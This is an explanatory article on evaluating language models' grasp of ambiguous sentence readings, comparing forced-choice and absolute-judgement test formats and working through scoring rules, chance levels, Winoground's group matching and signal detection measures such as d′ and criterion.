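# Forced choice between two readings and absolute judgement of one: what each shows about a language model's competence

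## Readings, the two test formats and the meaning of competence

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Researchers use two main formats to test how well a model interprets language. In an absolute judgement, the model receives one possible interpretation and judges or scores it. In a forced choice, it receives two and picks one. The same model can do well in one format and badly in the other, which makes it unclear whether the formats measure two abilities or one ability under different conditions. Few studies have tested the same interpretations of ambiguous text in both formats. Most of the evidence comes from the related tasks of judging whether sentences are grammatical and grading other models' answers.

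### One sentence, two readings

A reading is one interpretation of a text, written out as an unambiguous paraphrase. For example, "John and Anna are married" has the readings "John and Anna are married to each other" and "John and Anna are both married". The example comes from a dataset of ambiguous sentences in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which pairs it with the statement "John and Anna are not a couple". That statement contradicts the first reading but is compatible with the second.

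Ambiguity is different from a lack of detail. Someone who plans to visit "one of my sisters" leaves open which sister, but the phrase has a single clear meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out. A test with negation suggests that the married sentence is ambiguous, and doesn't just mean that both people have spouses without specifying who they are. Winter (2018), in *Symmetric predicates and the semantics of reciprocal alternations*, notes that "Dan and Sue haven't talked for ages" can be true of two people who talk to others all the time. Similarly, "John and Anna aren't married" can be true of two colleagues who each have a spouse at home. It would be false of them if the sentence had only the general meaning.

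Let M(x, y) mean "x is married to y". The each-other reading is M(John, Anna). The both-married reading is weaker, requiring only that M(John, x) for some x and M(Anna, y) for some y. Any couple who satisfy the each-other reading therefore satisfy the both-married reading, so the two are not exclusive. A model that answers "yes, they are both married" may only have drawn a consequence from the each-other reading, so the test question has to be about what the sentence means, not what follows from it.

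### The same item in both formats

On its own the sentence permits both readings, so a tester who wants a single right answer has to add some context. "John and Anna are married, but Anna has never met John's wife" leaves only the both-married reading. The prompts below adapt templates from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), which asked about grammaticality, to a question about readings. The absolute judgement looks like this:

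> Here is a text: John and Anna are married, but Anna has never met John's wife. Here is an interpretation of "John and Anna are married": John and Anna are both married. Is the interpretation correct? Respond with either Yes or No as your answer. Answer:

A companion prompt puts "John and Anna are married to each other" in the same slot, and there the right answer is No. The forced choice shows both candidates at once:

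> Here is a text: John and Anna are married, but Anna has never met John's wife. Here are two interpretations of "John and Anna are married": 1) John and Anna are both married. 2) John and Anna are married to each other. Which interpretation is better? Respond with either 1 or 2 as your answer. Answer:

A careful tester runs this prompt again with the candidates swapped, so that the right answer is 2.

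In work on model judges, which are language models that grade or compare texts, the two formats have different names. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the usual distinction as one between pointwise scoring (absolute judgement) and pairwise ranking (forced choice). Judges can also be given more than two possible answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the pointwise prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and the pairwise prompt accepts A, B or TIE. The tie option means the choice is not fully forced, because a model with slightly more evidence for A can still answer TIE.

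### From probabilities to a score

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model calculates a number z for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. After the absolute prompt above, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over all other tokens. A tester can take the more likely of the two words as the answer.

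To score an answer of several tokens, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it, or equivalently adds their logarithms. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the standard procedure for multiple-choice questions, in which the tester computes this score for each option and takes the highest-scoring option.

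The other method is to let the model write. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats, and the tester then looks for a Yes or a No in the result. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators more often use probabilities for models that have had only their first training, which have not learned the question-and-answer format, and written answers for models with further training. A written answer in the wrong form usually counts as an error, even if the content is right. But the most likely first token can differ from the answer the model goes on to write, so *My Answer is C* (2024) recommends inspecting the text. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and for these the probability of "Yes" straight after the prompt may have little relation to the final answer.

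Chance level is the average score a model would get by answering without regard to the content. In a forced choice between two candidates, it is 50%. In an absolute judgement, it depends on the mix of items. If half the candidates are correct, a model that always answers Yes scores 50%, but if all of them are correct, the same model scores 100%. Liu and colleagues address this by writing four statements about each reading: that the sentence may mean it, does not necessarily mean it, cannot mean it, and can only mean it. For an ambiguous sentence, two of these statements are true and two are false, so a model that always answers True scores 50%. A model that guesses at random has a (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, probability of getting all four right. Scores from guessing also vary around chance level on small tests. On 100 two-way items, a guessing model will often get anywhere from 40 to 60 correct.

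Testers try to make sure that a score reflects the feature they care about by using minimal pairs: two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The idea comes from work on grammar, where a tester can compare the probabilities of the two sentences without asking the model any question at all. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal reason for it. They treat the probability of a sentence as depending on how probable its message is and on whether the writer makes an error in expressing it. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small probability of an error, and K the number of different errors possible at one step. On their assumptions:

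- The correct sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m).
- A version with one error has a probability of about ε × (1 − ε) / K × P(m).

The ratio of the two probabilities is K/ε, which depends only on the error and not on the message. If the pair is badly matched, the message also affects the ratio. For example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but messages about "he" are so much more common than messages about Cordelia that a model could reasonably give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

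Readings are harder to match than grammatical forms. "John and Anna are both married" and "John and Anna are married to each other" differ in length and wording as well as meaning, so a model may favour one for reasons unrelated to the text. One remedy is to keep both paraphrases and change the context. If the text instead reads "John and Anna are married, and their wedding was in June", the each-other reading becomes the natural one, but the paraphrases stay the same. A model that favours one paraphrase regardless of context will then get one of the two contexts wrong. Testers can use this control in either format, because matching depends on the materials, not on how they are presented.

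### Competence and performance

Competence here is the model's capacity to work out which reading a text supports. Performance is what the model does under given test conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines need it too. Failure alone does not show whether competence is missing. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

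*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", which may seem to beg the question when applied to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails it by panicking. Millière and Rathkopf discuss several things that can make a competent model fail, including task demands irrelevant to the ability under test, too little computation before the model must answer, and interference between internal processes. The absolute prompt above makes at least one extra demand, since the model has to handle the word "interpretation" and decide what counts as a correct one.

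The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He reasons that people make slips when they run short of time or memory and can often recover when they get more of either, whereas a language model runs the same calculation every time, so more time would not help it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* argues, however, that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can contain information that is missing from its answers to questions about those sentences. On this view, the model's competence lies in the probabilities and its performance in the prompted answers. Katzir's point about time is also weaker now, because a model that writes out its reasoning does perform more computation before it answers. *Large Language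 Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) looks for competence further inside the model, in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Neither proposal applies easily to readings. The raw probability of a paraphrase depends heavily on how common its wording is, so interpretation cannot be measured directly in as simple a way as grammar can. If researchers examine activations instead, they may be able to extract a distinction that the model itself never uses.

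A single test score is direct evidence only of performance. A model's score of 70% also depends on the prompt, the method of extracting the answer and the rule for marking it, and changing any of these can change the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not prove its absence. Inferring competence from a score requires some further reason to think that the test conditions neither hid the ability nor let the model succeed without it.

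### Three explanations of a gap

A model may pick the right reading in a forced choice but judge single readings poorly. This gap has three possible explanations, which are weighed below. The model may have applied a different decision rule to the same evidence, seeing a second reading may have changed the evidence, or the answer format may have added a bias.

The decision rule could explain why a model does worse on absolute judgement than on forced choice. Shown each reading alone, the model might give Yes a probability of 0.9 for "both married" and 0.7 for "married to each other". Yes is likelier than No both times, so the model accepts both readings and gets one verdict wrong. But the correct reading, "both married", has the higher value, so a forced choice based on the same values would be correct. The model has the same information in both tests, but only the absolute judgement requires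 a suitable cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable readings. Psychologists measure the two separately, using sensitivity (d′) for how well the evidence distinguishes right from wrong and the criterion for how much evidence a judge requires before saying yes. If this explanation is correct, the tester can remove the difference between the two results by comparing the two probabilities of Yes, without running the model again.

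The values themselves may also change, because a language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, and in a forced choice the prompt includes the rival reading. *MENLO* (2025), a work on judging the quality of responses in 47 languages, suggests that a second candidate may anchor the judgement of the first. Placing "both married" beside "married to each other" raises the question of who is married to whom, which a model looking at one paraphrase might never have considered. Whether this counts in favour of the model's competence depends on what the test was for. If the aim is to find out whether a model can use the context to settle a known ambiguity, the second candidate may just remove an obstacle, as pen and paper do for a student with a long sum. But the forced choice supplies part of the answer if the test is meant to show whether the model detects the ambiguity unaided. A weak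 rival such as "John and Anna are divorced" helps even more, because almost any other candidate will beat it, and the model can choose that candidate without settling the ambiguity.

In MENLO's pairwise set-up, the model sees both candidates but grades each one separately. A tester can use this kind of design to distinguish the effect of seeing a second candidate from the effect of having to choose between the two.

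Answer-format biases are tendencies that operate regardless of the candidates. In a forced choice, a model may favour the first option or the label "1", and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this position effect as a drawback of pairwise designs that pointwise designs avoid. Averaging over the two orders stops the bias from favouring either candidate, but a model that always picks "1" will then score exactly 50%, however much information it has about the readings. The corresponding bias in absolute judgement is yes-bias, the tendency to accept candidates whether or not they are correct.

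Yes-bias complicates this three-way division, because a model biased towards the word "Yes" and a model that needs little evidence to accept a reading can give identical verdicts. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the question. If the prompt asks whether the reading is wrong, the model biased towards "Yes" will start rejecting readings it used to accept, while the model with the low standard will still accept them.

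## How the answers are scored

A tester with two readings of a text must decide how to present them and how to score the answers. Each prompt can contain one reading or both. The tester can then compare the value the model gives each reading with a fixed cut-off, or compare the two values with each other. Either presentation works with either kind of scoring, and the same model can score very differently depending on the combination. The two decisions are easy to confuse because absolute judgements are usually scored with a cut-off and forced choices with a comparison.

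### The four combinations

| | Threshold scoring | Comparison scoring |
|---|---|---|
| One reading per prompt | Ask "Is the interpretation correct?" about each reading, and mark each Yes or No separately. | Ask the same two questions, and check which reading got the higher probability of Yes. |
| Both readings in one prompt | Show both readings, ask for a Yes or No on each, and mark each answer separately. | Show both readings, ask "Which interpretation is better?", and check which label the model favours. |

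*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* used two opposite corners of this grid on the same grammatical minimal pairs. Six models first judged each sentence alone, and an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word, Yes or No, a higher probability than the other. The models then saw both sentences and chose 1 or 2. Every model that performed above chance did better when choosing between the two sentences. But both the presentation and the scoring changed between the experiments, so the improvement could have come from either.

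The scoring also varied within the single-sentence experiment. Prompted answers had to fall on the right side of a cut-off, whereas the raw sentence probabilities only had to be higher for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one. The raw probabilities generally did better, perhaps partly because they didn't need a cut-off.

Testers most often overlook the option of showing the candidates separately and comparing the answers. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, tried this on grammar. They asked whether each sentence of a minimal pair was grammatically acceptable, and calculated

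P(Yes | s) = p(Yes | s) / (p(Yes | s) + p(No | s)),

where s is the sentence and p is the probability the model gives to the word. The sentence with the higher result counted as the model's choice. Dividing by the sum matters when a model also gives some probability to other words. Suppose one sentence gets 0.45 for Yes and 0.15 for No, and the other gets 0.50 and 0.40. The second has the higher raw probability of Yes, but the first has the higher ratio, 0.75 against 0.56.

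Ide and colleagues also showed the same models both sentences at once and asked them to answer A or B. Both methods use comparison scoring, so this time the scoring rule stayed the same. Separate presentation gave higher accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 88.9% on the English benchmark with separate presentation and 81.9% with A or B. The exception was the base version of the same model, which got 73.6% with separate presentation and 77.4% with A or B. A preference for one letter explains part of the difference. Mixtral, for example, answered A 70% of the time on the English pairs. The earlier gain from showing both sentences may therefore come more from the scoring than from the presentation, although the models and prompts also differed.

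Few testers show a model both readings and then score its verdict on each one separately. MENLO's pairwise set-up comes close, since the model grades each of two responses shown together. A tester could compare each grade with a cut-off or compare the two grades with each other.

### Five measures and their chance levels

In the formulas below, a pair is one correct and one incorrect reading of the same text.

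| Measure | Formula | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts / all verdicts | 50% for coin flips |
| Balanced accuracy | (share of correct readings accepted + share of incorrect readings rejected) / 2 | 50% |
| Strict pair score | pairs with both verdicts right / all pairs | 25% for two independent coin flips |
| Comparison scoring | pairs in which the correct reading has the higher value / all pairs | 50% |
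| Tie-adjusted accuracy | (pairs in which the correct reading has the higher value + half the tied pairs) / all pairs | 50% |

A model that always says Yes gets a high plain accuracy if most of the readings are correct. Balanced accuracy removes this problem by averaging the fraction of correct readings the model accepts and the fraction of incorrect readings it rejects. A model that says Yes to a fraction q of the readings regardless of content accepts q of the correct ones and rejects 1 − q of the incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy is always one half. On a test made up entirely of pairs, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal.

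The strict pair score has a chance level of 25%, because two independent coin flips are both right a quarter of the time. *MME* (2023), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, uses this measure under the name "accuracy+". Each image comes with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and the model must get both right. The 25% applies only to a guesser who says Yes half the time. A guesser who says Yes with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which falls to 9% for one who says Yes nine times out of ten and to zero for one who always does. A strict pair score below 25% may therefore reflect a strong yes-bias, and does not show that the model lacks information about the readings.

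Comparison scoring has a chance level of 50% because values unrelated to the content are equally likely to fall in either order. A bias toward answering "yes" doesn't affect the score as long as it leaves the order of the two values unchanged.

### The same eight numbers, scored three ways

Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities to Yes for the readings of four texts, and the remaining probability to No. With a cut-off of 0.5, the more likely word then counts as the answer.

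| Item | Correct reading | Incorrect reading | Verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 | Both verdicts right? | Correct reading higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Yes, Yes | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes, Yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No, No | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes, Yes | no | no |

The model accepts three of the four correct readings and rejects one of the four incorrect ones, so its balanced accuracy is (75% + 25%) / 2 = 50%. It gets both verdicts right on no item, so its strict pair score is 0%. Comparison scoring gives it 75%. Nothing about the model has changed between these three results. (Four items are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real test, since a guesser would get at least three of the four comparisons right 31% of the time.)

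Moving the cut-off to 0.75 raises balanced accuracy to 75% and the strict pair score to 50%. But picking a cut-off after seeing the answers fits it to the test, so testers should choose it using separate items. No single cut-off can get every verdict right on both items 1 and 3, because it must be between 0.70 and 0.80 for item 1 and between 0.20 and 0.40 for item 3.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well the values separate correct readings from incorrect ones without requiring a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect reading, which may come from a different item. In the example, the correct reading has the higher value in 10 of the 16 possible combinations, so the AUC is 0.625, where chance is 0.5. Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast in the probabilities of English sentences. Comparisons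 within minimal pairs were right about 80% of the time, but the AUC over the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for length and word frequency. This fits their account of minimal pairs, because the message is roughly constant only within a pair.

### Ties

Comparison scoring also needs a rule for ties, which are common when a judge gives whole-number scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* counts an unresolved tie as half a right answer, because a random pick between the two would be right half the time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) does the same, as does *RankJudge* (2026) when it turns scores for single conversations into pairwise verdicts. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) counts ties as errors in its main measure, but also reports the share of pairs the judge decided and its accuracy on those pairs.

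The rules for scoring ties can give very different results. If a judge gets 40 of 100 pairs right and 10 wrong, and rates the two readings equally in the other 50, its score is 65% with half credit for ties, 40% with ties as errors and 80% with ties left out. A guesser with the same number of ties would get 50%, 25% and 50%.

With half credit for ties, tie-adjusted accuracy always equals balanced accuracy for paired Yes/No verdicts, because a pair earns full credit when both verdicts are right, half when one is right and none when both are wrong. If the model in the four-item example returned only Yes or No, it would give both readings of every text the same verdict, so all four pairs would be ties and both scores would be 50%. Counting ties as errors gives the strict pair score instead. Comparison scoring can therefore recover extra information only if the model's values are finer than Yes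 or No.

Sometimes a tie is the right answer. Without context, "John and Anna are married" permits both readings, and a tester may want to credit a model that favours neither. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, faced the same issue with metrics, the programs that score translations automatically. In their English–German data, human experts gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of translations. The paper's version of pairwise accuracy counts a pair as right if the metric orders the two translations as the experts did, or ties them when the experts did.

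Six translations that people scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 illustrate the difference. One metric ties the first four and swaps the last two, making one error in 15 pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, breaking all six ties. The new measure, which credits correct ties as well as correct rankings, gives the two metrics 93% and 60%, whereas three older statistics that ignored human ties gave the second metric a perfect score. A metric that tied every pair would get 53% on the English–German data, so chance level again depends on the materials.

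### Winoground and the matching rule

In one published case, a new scoring rule changed the conclusion about a whole group of models. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of 400 items, each with two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each caption belongs to one of the images. The benchmark tests pictures rather than ambiguous text, but a test of readings can have the same structure, with two contexts, two candidate descriptions and one best description for each context.

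The models see one image and one caption at a time, as *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) points out, and produce a number for how well they match. Let s₁₂ be the number for image 1 with caption 2, so that s₁₁ and s₂₂ belong to the correct combinations. Thrush and colleagues define three scores:

- The text score requires the right caption to win for each image: s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁. Chance is 1/4.
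- The image score requires the right image to win for each caption: s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂. Chance is 1/4.
- The group score requires all four inequalities. Chance is 1/6.

Chance on the group score is 1/6, which is higher than 1/16 because the four inequalities share numbers. All four hold exactly when the two correct combinations have the two highest numbers, and with random numbers each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to have them.

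Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below chance. The best, VinVL, got 14.5%, while people got 85.5%. The researchers concluded that the models were poor at working out how word order affects meaning. Some newer models did no better. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports group scores of 10.75% for SigLIP 2 and 13.25% for a larger version.

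The human score also comes from comparing judgements that were made separately. At least ten crowd workers said whether each caption matched each image, and s was the share who said yes. One caption described a kid with a magnifying glass looking at someone. All ten workers accepted it for both images, since the child has the magnifying glass in both, and the tie made the item fail. Thrush and colleagues suspect that people would score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions together.

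Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that the group score underestimates models. Their alternative, group matching, counts an item as right if the correct pairing has the higher total:

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁.

There are only two possible pairings, so chance is 1/2. The rule removes the effect of any general preference for one image or caption. If a model adds 0.2 to every combination that involves image 1, the 0.2 appears in both pairings' totals and cancels out. Under the group score, a large enough preference makes the item fail even if the model has some information about which caption fits. Thrush and colleagues had already noticed that many models scored 0% on items whose two images came from the same photo series, and took this as a sign that the models always chose the same image or the same caption.

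The new rule raised the scores greatly. The percentages in brackets put each score on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect result, so scores below chance are negative.

| | Group score | Group matching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.67 | 50 |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 (−11%) | 60.00 (20%) |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 (−8%) | 67.00 (34%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 (64%) | 91.38 (83%) |

Much of the rise from 10.25 to 67 comes from the higher chance level. Still, a model guessing on 400 items would usually score between 45% and 55%. Even CLIP-B16's 60% is therefore good evidence, hidden by the group score, that its numbers contain some information about which caption belongs to which image.

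The claim that GPT-4.1 outperformed people is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues compare its 91.38 under group matching with a human score of 85.5 under the group score. Any item that passes under the group score also passes under group matching, so people would score at least 85.5 under group matching.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that a model that succeeds at matching can be trained to succeed on the group score. Their SimpleMatch procedure picks the pairing with the higher total and then trains the model on that pairing until all four inequalities hold. By their own calculation, this would also raise a model that assigns scores at random from 16.7% to 50%. Only the margin above 50% is therefore evidence of hidden ability.

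The matching rule supplies information. If each of the two images can take either caption, there are four possible assignments. Group matching excludes the two that give both images the same caption, which leaves two. The tester has built into the rule the fact that exactly one pairing is right, so the model does not have to work that out.

Zhu and colleagues removed part of this help by ignoring the groups and assigning all the captions to all the images at once, still with one caption per image. SigLIP-B16 got 44.38% on Winoground, well above its group score. But a model could reach about 50% by finding the right group every time, perhaps from the word "lightbulb", and guessing within it, so the 44.38% is weak evidence that the model uses word order. On ColorSwap, a similar benchmark, the same model got 88%, which is too high to explain this way.

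Zhu and colleagues also used benchmarks in which each image comes with two or four captions and no second image. Group matching and the group score are then the same rule, so rescoring does not raise the results. They still improved the results, by up to 85.7% in relative terms, with a method called test-time matching. The model trains on the pairings it is most confident about, rescores the test items, and trains again on a larger set, without seeing the right answers. This raised SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67% to 72.5%. Because the training changes the model, these gains show what it can learn from the test materials.

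Group matching is useful for scoring readings because it allows for an "incorrect" reading that is partly right. Suppose a model is given the text about John and Anna's wedding in June and assigns a 0.95 probability of Yes to "married to each other" and 0.90 to "both married". For the text in which Anna has never met John's wife, it assigns 0.80 to "both married" and 0.10 to "married to each other". The model fails this item under the group score because "both married" gets a higher probability in the wedding text than in the text where it is the intended reading. Its answers are still sensible, since two people who are married to each other are both married. The model passes under group matching because the probabilities for the correct pairings of text and reading add up to 1.75, while those for the swapped pairings add up to 1.00. This comparison requires a second text. Someone who has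 only the wedding text and one proposed reading needs the model's judgement of that reading alone.

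## Sensitivity and criterion in the two formats

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, predicts how much the same judge's scores should differ between absolute judgement and forced choice. Under its usual assumptions, a judge gets more answers right in forced choice than in absolute judgement, even with the same information about each reading. These assumptions are approximations for both people and language models.

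### Evidence, hits and false alarms

The theory reduces everything a judge knows about a reading to one number, the evidence that the reading is correct. For a language model, a convenient measure is the logarithm of p(Yes)/p(No), which is zero when the two words are equally likely. Correct readings have more evidence on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence in each group follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the two curves have the same width. The judge says Yes whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed amount, the criterion.

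Memory researchers use the same scheme. As *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* explains, items people have seen before usually produce a stronger memory signal than new ones, and a person calls an item old if its signal is strong enough. A person's signal for one item can also vary between occasions. A language model computes essentially the same probabilities each time it gets the same prompt, so the spread in its evidence comes from differences between readings. For example, one correct paraphrase may be plainly worded and another clumsy.

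Saying Yes to a correct reading is a hit, and saying Yes to an incorrect one is a false alarm. Let H be the share of correct readings the judge accepts and F the share of incorrect readings it accepts. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x, and z is the reverse function, so z(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of the curve lies below 1. Then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
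- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those centres. A judge is unbiased when c = 0 and biased towards Yes when c is negative.

Suppose one model accepts 84% of correct readings and 50% of incorrect ones, and another accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of about 1, and both get 67% of their verdicts right on a balanced test. But c is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, so the first accepts too much and the second too little. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a benchmark that tests whether models call an outside tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it on most examples.

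Both formulas fail if a model accepts every correct reading, because z(1) is infinite. The usual repair adds half a hit and half a miss, but it cannot recover the missing information. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to distinguish word pairs they had generated from pairs supplied to them. Every model recognised all of its own pairs, so each had a corrected hit rate of about 0.997. The differences in d′ between models therefore came only from false alarms, and a model could get a high d′ just by rarely claiming a pair as its own. A tester can often avoid this problem by using the probabilities the model gives each verdict. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written each text. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, but the probabilities still varied enough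 to estimate sensitivity.

### One judge, two scores

To predict the scores, place the curve for correct readings at +d′/2 and the curve for incorrect ones at −d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The rates of saying Yes are then the ones *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses for a memory test:

- H = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

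In absolute judgement, an unbiased judge accepts a correct reading and rejects an incorrect one with the same probability, Φ(d′/2), which is therefore its accuracy.

In a forced choice, the judge picks the reading with more evidence, so it is right when the evidence for the correct reading minus the evidence for the incorrect one is above zero. This difference has a mean of d′/2 − (−d′/2) = d′. If the two amounts of evidence are independent, their variances add up to 2, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2. The judge's forced-choice accuracy is therefore Φ(d′/√2).

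For d′ = 1, accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, in absolute judgement and Φ(0.707), or 76.0%, in forced choice. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* also gives about 76% for people who must say which of two time intervals contained a signal.

Now give this judge a yes-bias of c = −1. It accepts 93.3% of correct readings and 69.1% of incorrect ones. Its accuracy falls to (93.3% + 30.9%) / 2 = 62.1%. If its two verdicts on a pair are independent, its strict pair score is 0.933 × 0.309, or 28.8%. Its forced-choice score remains 76.0%, because a criterion that applies equally to both readings has no effect on which has more evidence. The same calculation for other sensitivities gives:

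| d′ | Forced choice | Absolute, c = 0 | Absolute, c = −1 | Strict pair score, c = 0 | Strict pair score, c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 35.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 62.1% | 47.8% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 84.1% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 48.9% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% | 68.7% |

A single judge with the same competence in both formats therefore normally scores higher in forced choice. For the judge with d′ = 1 and c = −1, about half of the 14-point gap comes from the badly placed criterion. The other half would remain even with the best criterion, because a forced choice uses two pieces of evidence for one decision and an absolute judgement uses only one.

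This second part, Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/2), is never more than about 8.3 percentage points, which it reaches at a d′ of about 1.7. If a model does 20 points better in forced choice than in absolute judgement, either its criterion is off-centre or one of the assumptions is wrong.

When a tester shows the readings separately and compares the two probabilities of Yes, the expected score is again Φ(d′/√2), which under these assumptions equals the AUC. Laubrock uses this relation to calculate d′ as √2 × z(AUC). On this account, comparing separate answers should score the same as asking the model to choose. When Ide and colleagues tested grammar, however, separate presentation did better in 11 of 12 cases, so asking the model to choose A or B must have changed the evidence or added a bias.

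### Testing the assumptions

d′ can be misleading when the two curves have unequal widths. To check for this, a tester varies the cut-off and plots z(H) against z(F). If both curves are normal, the points form a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations. According to *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), a slope below 1 means the evidence for correct answers varies more than the evidence for incorrect ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions of a study of factual questions, with values as low as 0.52.

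When the standard deviations differ, d′ can depend heavily on the criterion. Suppose the evidence for correct readings has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, while the evidence for incorrect ones has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving a slope of 0.5. The judge scores 74.9% in a forced choice. But the d′ calculated from its Yes/No verdicts is 0.75 with a criterion at 0 and 1.5 with a criterion at 1.5. Applying the √2 rule to these values would give forced-choice scores of 70% and 86% for the same judge. A related measure, dₐ, avoids this dependence on the criterion by dividing the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. If the evidence is normally distributed and independent, forced-choice accuracy is Φ(dₐ/√2) even when the standard deviations differ.

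The evidence for two readings of one text is also unlikely to be independent. A convoluted sentence may make every paraphrase of it look doubtful, which lowers both values without changing the difference between them. If ρ is the correlation between the two values, forced-choice accuracy becomes Φ(d′/√(2(1 − ρ))). For d′ = 1, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises accuracy from 76.0% to 84.1%.

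Negative correlation has the opposite effect, and it may be common with readings that exclude each other. If a model treats every reason for one reading as a reason against the other, the second reading adds no information. At a correlation of −1, the forced-choice score is 69.1%, the same as for an unbiased absolute judgement. The size of the expected gap therefore depends on the kind of ambiguity. The strict pair score of the yes-biased judge varies much less, staying between 24% and 31% at every correlation.

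The sentence probabilities that Hu and colleagues studied suggest a positive correlation between the two sentences in a minimal pair. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, an accuracy of about 80% within pairs and an AUC of at most 0.75 over all sentences imply a correlation of at least about 0.36. The correlation may be different for verdicts on readings.

The criterion may also vary from one item to the next. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* points out that d′ from a yes/no memory test mixes variation in the memory signal with variation in the criterion. If a judge with d′ = 1 is unbiased on average but its criterion has a standard deviation of 1, its accuracy in absolute judgement falls from 69.1% to 63.8%. A forced choice between two readings doesn't need a criterion, so the judge's accuracy there would remain at 76.0%. A tester could easily mistake this variation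 in the criterion for a lack of information about the readings.

The last assumption is that showing two candidates together leaves the evidence for each unchanged. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested this on human vision. They reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories, then ran their own, which compared a forced choice between two time intervals with two successive yes/no judgements that had the same timing. They found little support for the claims that forced choice is unbiased and that it leaves sensitivity unchanged. In their own experiment, they also rejected the √2 rule.

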